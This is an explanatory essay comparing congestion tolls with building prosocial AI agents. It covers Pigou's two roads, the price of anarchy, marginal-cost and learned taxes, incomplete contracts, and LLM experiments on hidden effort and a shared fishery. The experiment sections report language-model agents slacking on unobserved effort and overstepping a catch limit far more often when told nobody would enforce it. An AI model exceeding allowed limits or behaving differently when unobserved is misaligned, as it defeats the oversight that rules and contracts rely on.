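# Building prosocial AI agents or charging tolls: two ways to make shared systems efficient

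## Why selfish agents waste shared capacity, and two ways to correct it

When many agents share a road, a server or a fishery, each one's use makes it worse for the rest. Economists call the cost that an agent's choice imposes on others an externality. When every agent considers only its own costs, the shared system delivers less than it could. A designer can charge agents for the harm they cause, or build agents that treat that harm as their own cost without being charged. For most of this problem's history the agents were people, and a city cannot set its commuters' values. A manufacturer, however, can set what a driverless car's routing software minimises.

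Driverless cars that choose their own routes are the standard example. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) simulates such cars, with selfish, altruistic or malicious routing aims, sharing the road with human drivers. The altruistic cars used the less attractive routes as well as the best one, and some of the human drivers changed route in response. Routing software already has some of this influence over people. According to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), a Google research team used Google Maps to reroute a small portion of drivers in ten US cities to spread traffic more evenly.

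Software agents meet the same problem when they share a rate limit, a provider's cap on requests per minute. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents at once on a single access key to Anthropic's models. Three crashed partway and lost about 135,000 tokens of work, although the service had enough capacity to handle all eleven one after another. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives the further examples of electric cars that compete for charging slots and hospital devices that share one wireless channel.

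Some of this waste comes from poor coordination rather than selfishness. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that all eleven agents would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, a delay that would have barely affected any of them. The experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) point to a similar fault: agents that receive the same input and apply similar rules make the same choice, so they all crowd a service or all leave it idle. In one task, the experimenters gave the population a collective loss and a target participation rate, but agents that shared an identifier still all made the same choice. Giving each agent different private random numbers brought the loss close to what independent choice would produce. Concern for the group did not correct the fault, and a toll might not either if every agent interprets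 it in the same way.

Making agents more sophisticated does not reliably fix the problem. Johnson had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a resource with room for one to six of them. When fewer than about half could fit, mixing different models and letting them learn from rewards made overload more frequent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the baseline that did best under scarcity had the ratio of capacity to population built in, and the models were not given that ratio.

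Tolls and altruism address another kind of waste, which remains even after every agent has learned what the others do and can't gain by choosing differently.

### Pigou's two roads

The simplest example comes from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), in which the economist Arthur Pigou imagined two roads between the same two places. Drivers free to choose would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome to drive. But shifting a few carts from one road to the other might greatly help the drivers who remained on the first while barely slowing those on the second, and a well-chosen tax could cause that shift.

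McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou used the roads to illustrate a mistaken claim about industries with diminishing returns, rather than to analyze traffic. The second edition, published in 1924, omitted the passage. That same year, Frank Knight showed that a private owner of the crowded road would set an efficient price without any tax. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s and applied it to actual traffic.

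The numbers usually used in Pigou's example were added later, and *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) uses them throughout. One unit of traffic has to get from a suburb to a station, for example. The first road is short and narrow, and its delay in hours equals x, the share of the traffic on it. The second is long and wide and takes one hour however many drivers use it. For a selfish driver, the first road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less if anybody uses the second. So everybody takes the first road, everybody travels for an hour, and the total delay is 1.

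Suppose instead that somebody could assign drivers to roads. With x on the first road and 1 − x on the second, the total delay is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half of the drivers now travel for half an hour and the other half for an hour, as before. Nobody is worse off than in the selfish outcome, which costs 4/3 as much in total. But the better split does not last if drivers are free to choose. Anyone on the long road can cut the journey to half an hour by switching, and each switch slows everyone on the short road slightly, until the whole saving has gone.

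A considerate driver needs to know the traffic, because neither road is always the cooperative choice. If every driver took the long road, the total delay would be 1 again. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which argues for building prosocial agents, distinguishes congestion from the prisoner's dilemma, where the same action is always cooperative. On a crowded network, the best action depends on what others are doing.

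### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

The two roads form a *congestion game*, in which agents choose among shared resources and each resource gets worse as more agents use it. A road's *latency function* ℓ(x) is its delay when it carries traffic x, so here the two functions are ℓ(x) = x and ℓ(x) = 1. The game is at *equilibrium* when no agent, judging by its own measure, can do better by changing only its own choice. Pigou's example treats traffic as a continuum of negligibly small drivers, which makes it a *nonatomic* game. An *atomic* game has a finite number of agents, each large enough to affect delays, such as eleven coding agents sharing one key.

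The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, taken over a class of games. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In a nonatomic game all equilibria have the same total cost, so the two ratios are equal.

In atomic games, equilibria can differ in total travel time. Suppose two large drivers each control half of the traffic. If both take the short road, each travels for an hour and neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The total, weighted by each driver's share of traffic, is 1 hour. If they split up, the one on the long road travels for an hour and the other for half an hour, for a total of 3/4 of an hour. This is also an equilibrium, because the driver on the long road would still need an hour after joining the other. The split is optimal, so the best equilibrium matches the optimum,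 while the worst takes 4/3 as long.

In nonatomic networks of any size or complexity, the ratio is also at most 4/3 if every delay rises linearly with traffic. For atomic games with linear delays and agents of equal size, Roughgarden gives a maximum of 5/2. Steeper delays can make the ratio much larger. If the short road's delay is x¹⁰ instead of x, selfish drivers all still take it, and the trip still takes an hour. The best plan sends about a fifth of the drivers the long way, which cuts the short road's delay to under six minutes. Total delay under selfish routing is about 3.5 times the total under this plan, and the ratio grows without limit as the curve steepens. Shared software services may be closer to this steep case than to the linear one. On Agyemang and colleagues' simulated server, five uncoordinated agents running at once all finished, but ten running at once all failed.

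### A toll equal to the harm

Traffic of x on a road with delay ℓ(x) contributes x · ℓ(x) to the total. When a little more traffic joins, the total rises at the rate

ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the latency function. The first term is the newcomer's own delay, which a selfish driver already takes into account. The second is the slowdown ℓ′(x) multiplied by the x others who suffer it, and this is the externality. The *marginal-cost toll* is a charge of exactly x · ℓ′(x).

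The slope is 1 on Pigou's short road, so the toll there is x, and the long road has a slope of zero and therefore no toll. Drivers now compare a delay plus toll of x + x on the short road with 1 on the long road, and traffic settles at the best split, x = 1/2. Roughgarden credits Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and C. B. Winsten with the general proof, published in 1956, that marginal-cost tolls make the best flow an equilibrium in any nonatomic network with reasonably smooth delays. The proof assumes that all drivers trade time against money at the same known rate.

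At the best split, half of the drivers pay a toll worth half an hour, so the revenue averages the equivalent of a quarter of an hour per driver. That equals the average delay saved. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) point out in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that drivers come out ahead only if the money returns to them in some form.

### An agent that minds

Now remove the toll and change the driver. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, define an altruistic agent by the cost it perceives:

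(1 − α) · own cost + α · social cost

The social cost is the total cost to everyone, including the agent. The *altruism level* α ranges from 0 for an entirely selfish agent to 1 for an agent that cares only about the social cost.

A negligibly small driver barely moves the total, but its own delay is an equally small part of that total, so the comparison works per unit of traffic. Taking a road costs the driver ℓ(x) and raises the social cost by ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x). Put both into the formula and it becomes

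(1 − α) · ℓ(x) + α · [ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)] = ℓ(x) + α · x · ℓ′(x)

At α = 1, this equals the delay plus the marginal-cost toll. A full altruist and a selfish driver who pays the full toll therefore rank the roads in the same order at every level of traffic, so a population of either kind has the same equilibria. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) describes marginal-cost pricing as a way to induce "artificial altruism". *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008) defines a driver's perceived cost as a weighted combination of their own delay and the extra delay they cause others.

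In Pigou's example, a driver with altruism level α sees a cost of (1 + α) · x on the short road, where x is the share of drivers using it, and a cost of 1 on the long road. Traffic settles where these costs are equal, at x = 1/(1 + α).

| Altruism level α of every driver | Traffic on the short road | Total delay | Share of the avoidable delay removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.84 | 64% |
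| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.78 | 89% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 100% |

The same rows describe selfish drivers who pay only a fraction α of the full toll, or who pay all of it but whose *toll sensitivity*, the delay they would accept to avoid one unit of toll, is α instead of 1. On these two roads, at least, partial altruism in every driver removes most of the waste.

Huang and colleagues instead have the agent add λ times total welfare to its own payoff, where λ, the *prosociality weight*, has no upper limit. Dividing this sum by 1 + λ shows that this is the same agent with α = λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 corresponds to α = 1/2.

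Engineers can build the toll formula into an agent's reward. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), simulated cars learn routes by trial and error, using one reward for short travel time and a second based on marginal cost. The second reward is intended to bring the cars to the optimum faster, and it involves no payment.

### Where tolls and altruism part

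Tolls and altruism can lead drivers to the same routes but leave them with very different burdens. Under the toll, a driver on the short road spends half an hour and pays a toll equivalent to another half hour, while a driver on the long road spends an hour and pays no toll, so both bear the equivalent of an hour. Two altruists on the same roads would also travel for half an hour and an hour, but nothing would make up the difference. They might take turns over many days. But if a car regularly picks the long road, its owner loses time so that others can travel faster, and may want a different car.

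The two methods also require checking different things. A toll collector has to detect who is on the road and estimate how delay rises with traffic, but the only thing it needs to know about drivers' values is how much each would pay to save a given amount of time. Altruism needs no toll collector, but somebody must be confident about each agent's objective. Huang and colleagues call for methods that certify an agent's cooperativeness to those it deals with, because selfish agents can otherwise exploit prosocial ones.

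The algebra also assumed that all drivers are alike. If every driver is fully altruistic, the equilibrium is optimal on any nonatomic network. But Brown shows that when altruists share the roads with selfish drivers, or when some drivers ignore the tolls, total delay on some networks is higher than with purely selfish traffic. In atomic games, Chen and colleagues found that even when all players are equally altruistic, the worst equilibrium can get worse as their altruism rises.

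## The case for tolls

Supporters of tolls argue that the collector needs to know very little about the agents. A camera or a server log shows who used the crowded road and when, which is enough to send a bill. The collector doesn't have to find out whether an agent that appears considerate really is. The toll works on both a commuter and a delivery company's routing program, as long as each would rather not pay. If traffic patterns change, the operator can change the charge overnight, whereas changing what agents value means retraining or replacing them.

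### The theorem behind the toll

*Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, 1955) extended the argument from Pigou's two roads to whole networks, with charges called "efficiency tolls". It began as a RAND Corporation report, and Yale University Press published it as a book the next year. According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), the book's reviewers missed the importance of its mathematics, and researchers took more than a decade to notice it.

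The proof treats an equilibrium as the solution to a minimisation problem. Let c(x) be everything that a driver on a given road bears, in delay and toll, when the road carries traffic x. For each road, take the area under this cost curve from zero up to the current traffic, and add up the areas:

Σ ∫₀ˣ c(s) ds

Moving a little traffic from one route to another changes this sum by the difference between the two routes' costs. If costs rise with traffic, the sum is therefore lowest exactly when traffic is at equilibrium, meaning no driver can find a cheaper route.

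Without tolls, c(s) is just the delay ℓ(s), so the sum that selfish drivers minimise is not the total delay. The marginal-cost toll changes c(s) to ℓ(s) + s · ℓ′(s), which is the derivative of s · ℓ(s). The area under that curve from 0 to x is x · ℓ(x), the total delay on the road. Drivers who each choose the route with the lowest delay plus toll therefore minimise the total delay together.

On Pigou's two roads, the sum without the toll is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest when everyone takes the short road. With the toll, the sum becomes x² + (1 − x), which equals the total delay and is lowest at x = 1/2.

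The theorem covers every equilibrium on a nonatomic network of any shape, provided that delay plus toll rises with traffic. This condition holds whenever each road's delay grows at a steady or increasing rate. Tolls achieve less in atomic games.

### Drivers who value time differently

The theorem also assumes that all drivers value their time equally, which real drivers don't. Extending the marginal-cost formula directly would mean charging drivers different amounts for the same road, and the toll collector would need to know how much each driver values time. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that a single fixed toll per road is enough. Their result covers any network with one origin and one destination, and other researchers later extended it to general networks.

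Suppose that half of the drivers on Pigou's roads have a toll sensitivity of 1/2, meaning each would accept half an hour of delay to avoid one unit of toll, and the other half have a sensitivity of 2. At the best split, with half the traffic on each road, the short road saves half an hour. Drivers in the first group will pay up to 1 unit for that, and drivers in the second group will pay up to 1/4. Any toll between 1/4 and 1 therefore produces the best split, with the first group on the short road and the second on the long one, and the collector doesn't need to know which group a driver belongs to.

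The right tolls are harder to find on a large network. Cole and colleagues imagine a planner who raises the toll, up to a very high cap, on every road with more traffic than is optimal and lowers it on every road with less. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged. The hard part is showing that these tolls produce the optimal traffic. If they did not, some drivers would be paying the maximum toll on overcrowded roads while underused roads were free, which cannot happen if the cap is high enough.

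This argument proves that suitable tolls exist but doesn't show how to calculate them. A linear program can do so if there are finitely many types of driver and delays rise at a steady or increasing rate as traffic grows. It can also find the set of tolls that costs drivers the least. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) uses the same technique to determine when tolls can keep drivers who value time differently in a traffic pattern that gives up some efficiency for fairness.

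The planner still needs to know how sensitivity to tolls is distributed across the population, and tolls set without that knowledge can do harm. Every driver must also be at least slightly sensitive to tolls. If 60% of drivers ignored them, those drivers would stay on Pigou's short road, and no toll could reduce its traffic to half of all drivers.

Cole and colleagues value every driver's time equally. A planner might instead weight each hour by what the driver would pay to save it. The harm done by one more car would then depend on who else is on the road. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, credits the economist William Sandholm with showing that when drivers are alike, tolls that are continually adjusted to match the current harm lead them to the optimum from any starting point as they learn. When drivers value their time differently, such tolls can leave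 traffic stuck in a worse equilibrium, even if the planner sees exactly who is driving where.

Fujishima proposes a cruder scheme that works better in this case. The planner counts only the total traffic on each road, assumes the mix of drivers that would be there at the optimum, and sets the tolls accordingly. The tolls are wrong at first but become correct as traffic settles. The proof covers two groups of drivers on a simple network, and the planner must know each group's size and value of time.

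### Tolls that need no forecast of demand

A toll fixed in advance normally depends on a traffic forecast. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) works through a mistaken forecast on Pigou's roads. The planner expects a quarter of a unit of traffic and sets the marginal-cost toll for that amount, 1/4, but a full unit arrives. Three quarters of it takes the short road, and total delay is 13/16, compared with 3/4 at the optimum and 1 without a toll. Even with a forecast this wrong, the toll achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in delay.

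A toll of 1/2 would have been right at any level of demand. When total traffic is below 1/2, everybody should use the short road, and the toll is too small to make anyone avoid it. When total traffic is above 1/2, the toll keeps the short road's traffic at the efficient level.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that tolls of this kind exist on every network where each road's delay has the form t + a · x^β, with the same exponent β for all roads. Here t is the travel time on an empty road, x is the amount of traffic, and a sets how strongly traffic slows travel. The US Bureau of Public Roads proposed functions of this type for traffic models, so the condition is less unusual than it may look. But for any other shape of delay curve, there is a network of two parallel roads on which no single toll suits every level of demand. Some networks also need negative tolls, meaning that the operator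 pays people to use certain roads.

Tolls can instead vary with traffic. A marginal-cost toll depends only on a road's traffic and the slope of its delay curve, so the operator can set each road's toll using data from that road alone. In *Stability and optimality of multi-scale transportation networks with distributed dynamic tolls*, Maggistro and Como (2018) model drivers who gradually revise their routes as they learn about congestion and prices. Their tolls bring traffic close to the optimum from any starting point, and the operator doesn't need to know the demand or the network's layout. In a simulation on a five-link network, traffic settled after about 217 units of time, compared with 250 under fixed tolls set with full knowledge of the optimum.

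These drivers adapt more slowly than the tolls do. In *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021), the operator instead updates tolls more slowly than travelers change routes, and traffic still reaches the optimal load.

### A learned tax for learning agents

These results all assume a known delay function, but in many shared environments nobody can write one down, and the harm one agent does to another may only show up many steps later. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2025) learns the tax instead.

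Their agents learn by reinforcement, each trying to increase its own reward. A separate "tax planner" learns alongside them. At each step it observes the whole environment and every agent's action, then sets a tax rate and an allowance rate for each agent. Agent i's reward changes by

−θᵢ · rᵢ + δᵢ · Σ θⱼ · rⱼ

where rᵢ is its original reward, θᵢ its tax rate and δᵢ its share of the tax collected from everyone. The planner's own reward is the sum of all agents' original rewards. A "bank" lets it save revenue for later allowances, and a penalty during training discourages it from taxing much more or less than it pays out.

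Hua and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Escape Room, one agent can open a door and earn 10 points, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1 point. Selfish agents wait for somebody else to pull it. The best total is 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull. The taxed agents reached the best total in both versions and escaped in one step. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. Agents trained with LIO, a method in which they learn to reward one another directly, came close to the best total but sometimes stopped cooperating.

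In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing unless somebody clears waste, which earns nothing. On maps with two agents, the taxed agents came close to the best possible result, while LIO did not learn an efficient policy. In another baseline, agents had a built-in social motive, an aversion to unequal rewards. They did nearly as well as possible on the smaller map but much worse than ordinary selfish learners on the larger one.

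Five agents on a still larger map developed a division of labor. One cleaned full time and received large allowances, two split their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two harvested and paid heavy taxes. Hua and colleagues report the Cleanup results as learning curves, without numerical final scores.

This is good evidence that a planner can learn whom to tax without a formula for the harm, but weaker evidence that tolls would work on agents that somebody else built. The tax worked because it changed the reward the agents trained on, and a designer who controls that reward could have added the other agents' welfare to it directly. The planner also saw everything that every agent did, which few toll collectors could.

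### What an AI agent could pay with

Tolls would most obviously be charged in money. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) reviews proposals to tax the electricity that data centers use, the number of computing operations each company performs, or the tokens a provider sells to users. Such taxes discourage waste in general, but a flat tax on tokens is the same at quiet hours as at busy ones. A congestion toll would be close to zero when the servers were idle and would rise as they filled.

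A system could also charge in compute or in queue position. It could give each agent a budget of requests and deduct more from it at busy times, or it could move heavy users toward the back of the queue. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pinhas Naor's 1969 paper on regulating queues with tolls. People who join a queue ignore the wait they impose on those behind, just as drivers ignore the cars behind them.

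Prices also carry information that a shared rule of good behavior may lack. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes a protocol that internet hosts already share. Each host raises its sending rate step by step while the network is clear and cuts it sharply when congestion appears. If all hosts comply, each ends up with a fair share of the capacity, however urgent its traffic is. Real-time bandwidth prices would reveal which traffic is urgent, because its owners would pay more to send it.

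A charge in any of these currencies works only if the agent takes it into account in its decisions. A routing program responds if its cost function adds the toll to the travel time. A learning agent responds if the charge reduces the reward it trains on, as in LOPT. A language-model agent with a spending limit has a reason to economise if it can see the price and a request at a busy time leaves it less to spend on the rest of its task. But an agent whose owner pays its bills without paying attention to them has a toll sensitivity of zero, like the drivers who stay on Pigou's short road at any price. Queue position has the advantage of working on any agent that tries to avoid delay, even one with no money to spend.

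### Can the right toll lead to the wrong equilibrium?

*Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan, 2021) shows that a toll equal to the harm can support more than one equilibrium, and that there is no limit to how many times worse the worst can be than the best. In the paper's basic model, people choose between driving and an alternative such as a bus, and congestion delays everyone, including bus passengers. The planner knows how congestion depends on traffic but not how much people dislike the bus.

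Tolls can fail when a road is so jammed that one more car adds almost no delay. Suppose everyone's delay rises steadily to 54 minutes as the share of people driving goes from zero to 90%, and the last 10% add almost nothing. Taking the bus is as inconvenient as 3 minutes of delay. If nobody drives, the toll is equivalent to an hour of delay, so everyone stays on the bus and loses 3 minutes. But if everyone drives, the toll is equivalent to only about 36 seconds, which is too little to make anyone switch to the bus. Everyone then loses 54 minutes, 18 times as much, even though the toll is correct by Pigou's formula in both cases.

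Overloaded computer services may well behave like this. On Agyemang and colleagues' simulated server, ten agents running at once all failed, so an eleventh would have done almost no further harm. A toll equal to its marginal harm would have been close to zero just when reducing the load mattered most.

On ordinary roads, where each extra car does at least as much harm as the one before, Babaioff and colleagues confirm that the Pigouvian toll leads only to the optimum. Where harm levels off, a constant toll is safer. Let H be the ratio of the largest to the smallest marginal harm across all levels of traffic. If the constant toll is the geometric mean of those two harms, the cost of the worst equilibrium is at most √H times the optimal cost. Under the Pigouvian toll, that multiple can grow in proportion to H. In the example, H is 100 and the constant toll is worth 6 minutes, which is enough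 to send everyone to the bus.

No toll that depends only on traffic can improve on √H in general, so the guarantee is weak when H is very large. This limit exists because the planner doesn't know how much people want to drive, and with that information the planner could set a toll that worked.

The objection doesn't favor altruism over tolls either. A fully altruistic driver in the jam would keep driving, because switching to the bus would mean 3 minutes of nuisance for the driver and save everyone else 36 seconds.

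## The case for building prosocial agents

Tolls can cover only harm that somebody can detect. When two companies' software agents build a product together, an outsider can't easily tell careful work from careless work. Huang and colleagues argue that rules and payments will always leave gaps like this one, so developers should build agents that give weight to others' welfare.

### Incomplete contracts

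Their argument uses the theory of *incomplete contracts*, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed. An incomplete contract does not say what should happen in some situations that matter. Writing a clause for every unlikely event may cost too much, and some events are too complicated to describe. The parties may also both know a fact that neither can prove in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, had already applied the theory to the instructions people give AI. They proposed research on AI that could fill gaps in instructions as people do, by drawing on the external structure that supports human contracts.

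Huang and colleagues apply it to groups of agents. Their "mechanism" is any rule a designer can impose, including fines, bonuses, caps and recommendations, so it also covers tolls.

Suppose two firms' agents are writing software together. Each can cooperate or defect, which everybody can see, and each can also work hard or slack, which nobody else can see. With payoffs built by Huang and colleagues' formula for a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort, using convenient numbers, two selfish agents both defect and each gets −2. A contract can ban defection. The agents then face this game, with the row agent's payoff first:

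| | Other works hard | Other slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

The total is highest, at 20, when both agents work hard. But either agent could then gain 2 by slacking, and no fine can prevent this because the record shows both agents as cooperating whether they slack or not. Any fine or bonus would therefore be the same in both cases. Selfish agents can sustain a total of at most 19, with one working hard while the other slacks.

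Now let each agent add λ times the total to its own payoff. If the other works hard, working hard is worth 10 + 20λ and slacking is worth 12 + 19λ. An agent with λ above 2, which is equivalent to an altruism level α above 2/3, therefore works hard, and would do so even if the other slacked.

Prosociality closes the small gap that the contract leaves. The contract raised total welfare from −4 to 19, and prosociality raises it to 20. In every Prisoner's Dilemma built with this formula, banning defection recovers the same share of the lost welfare, 23/24, provided that the selfish agents settle on the better of their equilibria.

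### The cooperation-gap theorem

For the general case, Huang and colleagues start from *states*, the situations that the agents may face. The designer can't distinguish every state, so their language groups states into cells. Any fine, bonus or cap that applies in one state of a cell applies in all of that cell's states. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states, so any fixed instruction will be wrong in at least one.

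But an incontractible cell doesn't guarantee a loss. Suppose two agents want the only free slot on a server. One has an urgent job worth 10 and the other has a job worth 2, but the operator doesn't know which is which. No fixed assignment is right in both states. If the operator charges 5 for the slot in both states, though, only the agent with the urgent job will pay. A loss can also occur without an incontractible cell. In the software example, working hard is always best for both agents, but effort is hidden, so payments can't depend on it.

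The theorem also requires *strict incontractibility*, which means that whatever mechanism the designer picks, there is some chance of a state in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The *cooperation gap* is the best possible welfare minus the welfare of the best selfish equilibrium, averaged over all states. This difference is positive in the states that the condition describes and never negative in the others, so the average is greater than zero.

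This proof is valid, but its condition nearly assumes the conclusion, so the result's importance depends on how often that condition holds. For dilemmas in which an agent always gains by defecting, Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds in two cases. In the first, defection leaves no evidence, like slacking in the example. In the second, punishment is limited, and an agent gains more by defecting than the designer can take away.

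The condition fails if the designer can verify everything relevant or can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. It would therefore be too strong to say that no mechanism works, so the ICML 2026 abstract by Huang and colleagues limits the result to "common" mechanisms ("realistic" in another version).

They also acknowledge an older objection. In 1999 the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that if parties can estimate the payoffs and commit never to renegotiate, a contract written in terms of payoffs could do as well as one that describes future events. Other economists have disputed those assumptions, especially the commitment never to renegotiate.

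### Is there a minimum loss?

A corollary shows that every mechanism leaves a gap of at least η, where η is a fixed positive number that is the same for all mechanisms. The theorem alone does not imply this, because there are infinitely many mechanisms, and their gaps could all be positive but shrink toward zero, as in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...

Huang and colleagues supply the missing step with two more quantities. Let γ be the smallest welfare loss from any combination of actions that isn't the best, and let p be the probability of the least likely state. Every mechanism fails in at least one state, that state has probability at least p, and the failure reduces welfare by at least γ. The gap is therefore at least η = p · γ.

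This works if there are finitely many states and actions and the agents don't randomise their actions. If they can randomise, the loss could become arbitrarily small, because they might play the best combination 99% of the time, or 99.9%, or even more often. The bound may also be tiny in practice. With a million equally likely states, it is only a millionth of γ. In the software example there is one state and γ is 1, so the minimum loss is 1, the same as the loss that remains under the ban on defection.

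### What prosocial agents need to know

Huang and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a large enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state. But they assume that the agents have the information needed to identify that outcome, and that the designer cannot make the rules depend on that information. The comparison therefore partly reflects this difference in information.

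This is reasonable for hidden effort, because each agent knows how hard it is working. It's less reasonable when the state is a fact about the world, such as how quickly fish will breed next month. If no agent knows this, they won't know how much to catch, even if they care about the group. If only some of them know, agents that all want the same total have no reason to mislead one another, which is an advantage over selfish agents. But the theorem doesn't model that exchange of information.

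Two other results support prosociality. Raising λ never removes an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents already had. In dilemmas where each agent always does better by defecting, every agent earns more when all cooperate in the best way than in the selfish equilibrium. In the software example, each would earn 10 instead of −2. This comparison assumes there is no contract, however. Once a contract has banned defection, an agent that slacks while its partner works earns 12, so it would earn 2 less if both became prosocial.

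### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) in 27,000 one-shot games. Each game was either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt (where cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too). The models read each game as a story with explicit payoffs, such as two AI companies deciding whether to tighten safeguards against fraud. Some games involved only a visible choice, and others also involved hidden effort.

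In some runs the agents first negotiated for up to five turns, and they knew that the contract could not mention effort. Any agreement was either an unenforced promise or a contract that another model turned into code. The code could fine players, transfer points or override their visible choices. Some agents were prompted to maximise their own payoff, others to maximise the group's total, and a third set had neither instruction.

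The table gives average "efficiency" in the games with hidden effort, meaning the percentage of plays that reached exactly the best total.

| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | Unprompted | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |
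| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |

With enforced contracts, prosocial agents outperformed selfish ones by about 60 percentage points in a Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort. Without hidden effort, the difference fell to 16 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This contrast is good evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that contracts and prosociality are substitutes when a contract can cover everything important, and complements when it can't.

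The size of the gap is less convincing, because most of it comes from telling agents to be selfish. Unprompted agents with an enforced contract reached the best total 87.3% of the time, less than 13 percentage points behind prosocial agents. Even an unenforced agreement raised the rate for unprompted agents from 9.2% to 88.7%. The example prompt for such an agreement included an instruction to honor the commitment, so some of this increase may come from agents following that instruction. But the increase also suggests that a developer might get most of the benefit from agents that keep their word, without making them care about others' welfare in general.

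The efficiency measure also exaggerates the loss, because it counts a total of 19 instead of 20 as a complete failure. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial agents earned without contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 87% in the Stag Hunt. Some of the remaining loss came from weak contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only 82% of the selfish agents' visible choices were cooperative, although a stricter contract could have prevented open defection.

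The agents here were also prosocial only because a prompt told them to maximise the group's total, which amounts to an infinite λ, and they were shown the payoffs. The near-perfect scores show that the models could follow this instruction and find the best outcome, but not that training can produce the same concern or that it would persist in a long task where nobody lists the payoffs.

### A shared fishery

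The 900 fishing simulations were harder. Five agents shared a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent chose its catch, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to that limit. Fishing ended if the stock fell below 5 tons. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the group could catch 600 tons over the 12 months without depleting the lake. In half of the runs the growth factor varied, and the fish multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5. The number of agents told to maximise the group's catch ranged from zero to five.

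Averaged over all contract types, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones increased the group's catch by about 120 tons and made the fishery last about four months longer. It also reduced overfishing and made the catches slightly more equal. When growth was random, the catch increased by 109 tons. Unenforced agreements added only about 30 tons, whether growth was random or not.

Enforced contracts did not raise the catch. With predictable growth, they lowered it by about 28 tons compared with no contract. The agents often set limits far below what the lake could sustain and then failed to revise them. One group of GPT-4o agents capped each catch at 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. The agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds where a contract was provably inefficient.

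This result is stronger evidence about the models' ability to write contracts than about the limits of contracts. With predictable growth, a cap of 10 tons each would have been enough, and a competent regulator could have written it. The random version is closer to the theorem, because a contract can't be written with next month's growth in mind, but the agents couldn't predict that growth either.

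Telling agents that a limit would be enforced also made them less likely to try to exceed it. In a side experiment, Grok 4.1 Fast agents in the fishery exceeded a 3-ton limit in 84.7% of decisions when the prompt said that nobody would enforce it, and tried to exceed the same limit in 51.3% when the prompt said it would be enforced. In the one-shot games, the violation rates were 27.3% and 4.0%, respectively. The experiment used only one model, so the size of the effect could differ in others.

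### How prosocial are models by default?

Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the games without hidden effort, contracts or instructions about selfishness. They assumed that agents are more likely to choose better actions, and estimated λ together with how consistent the agents' choices are.

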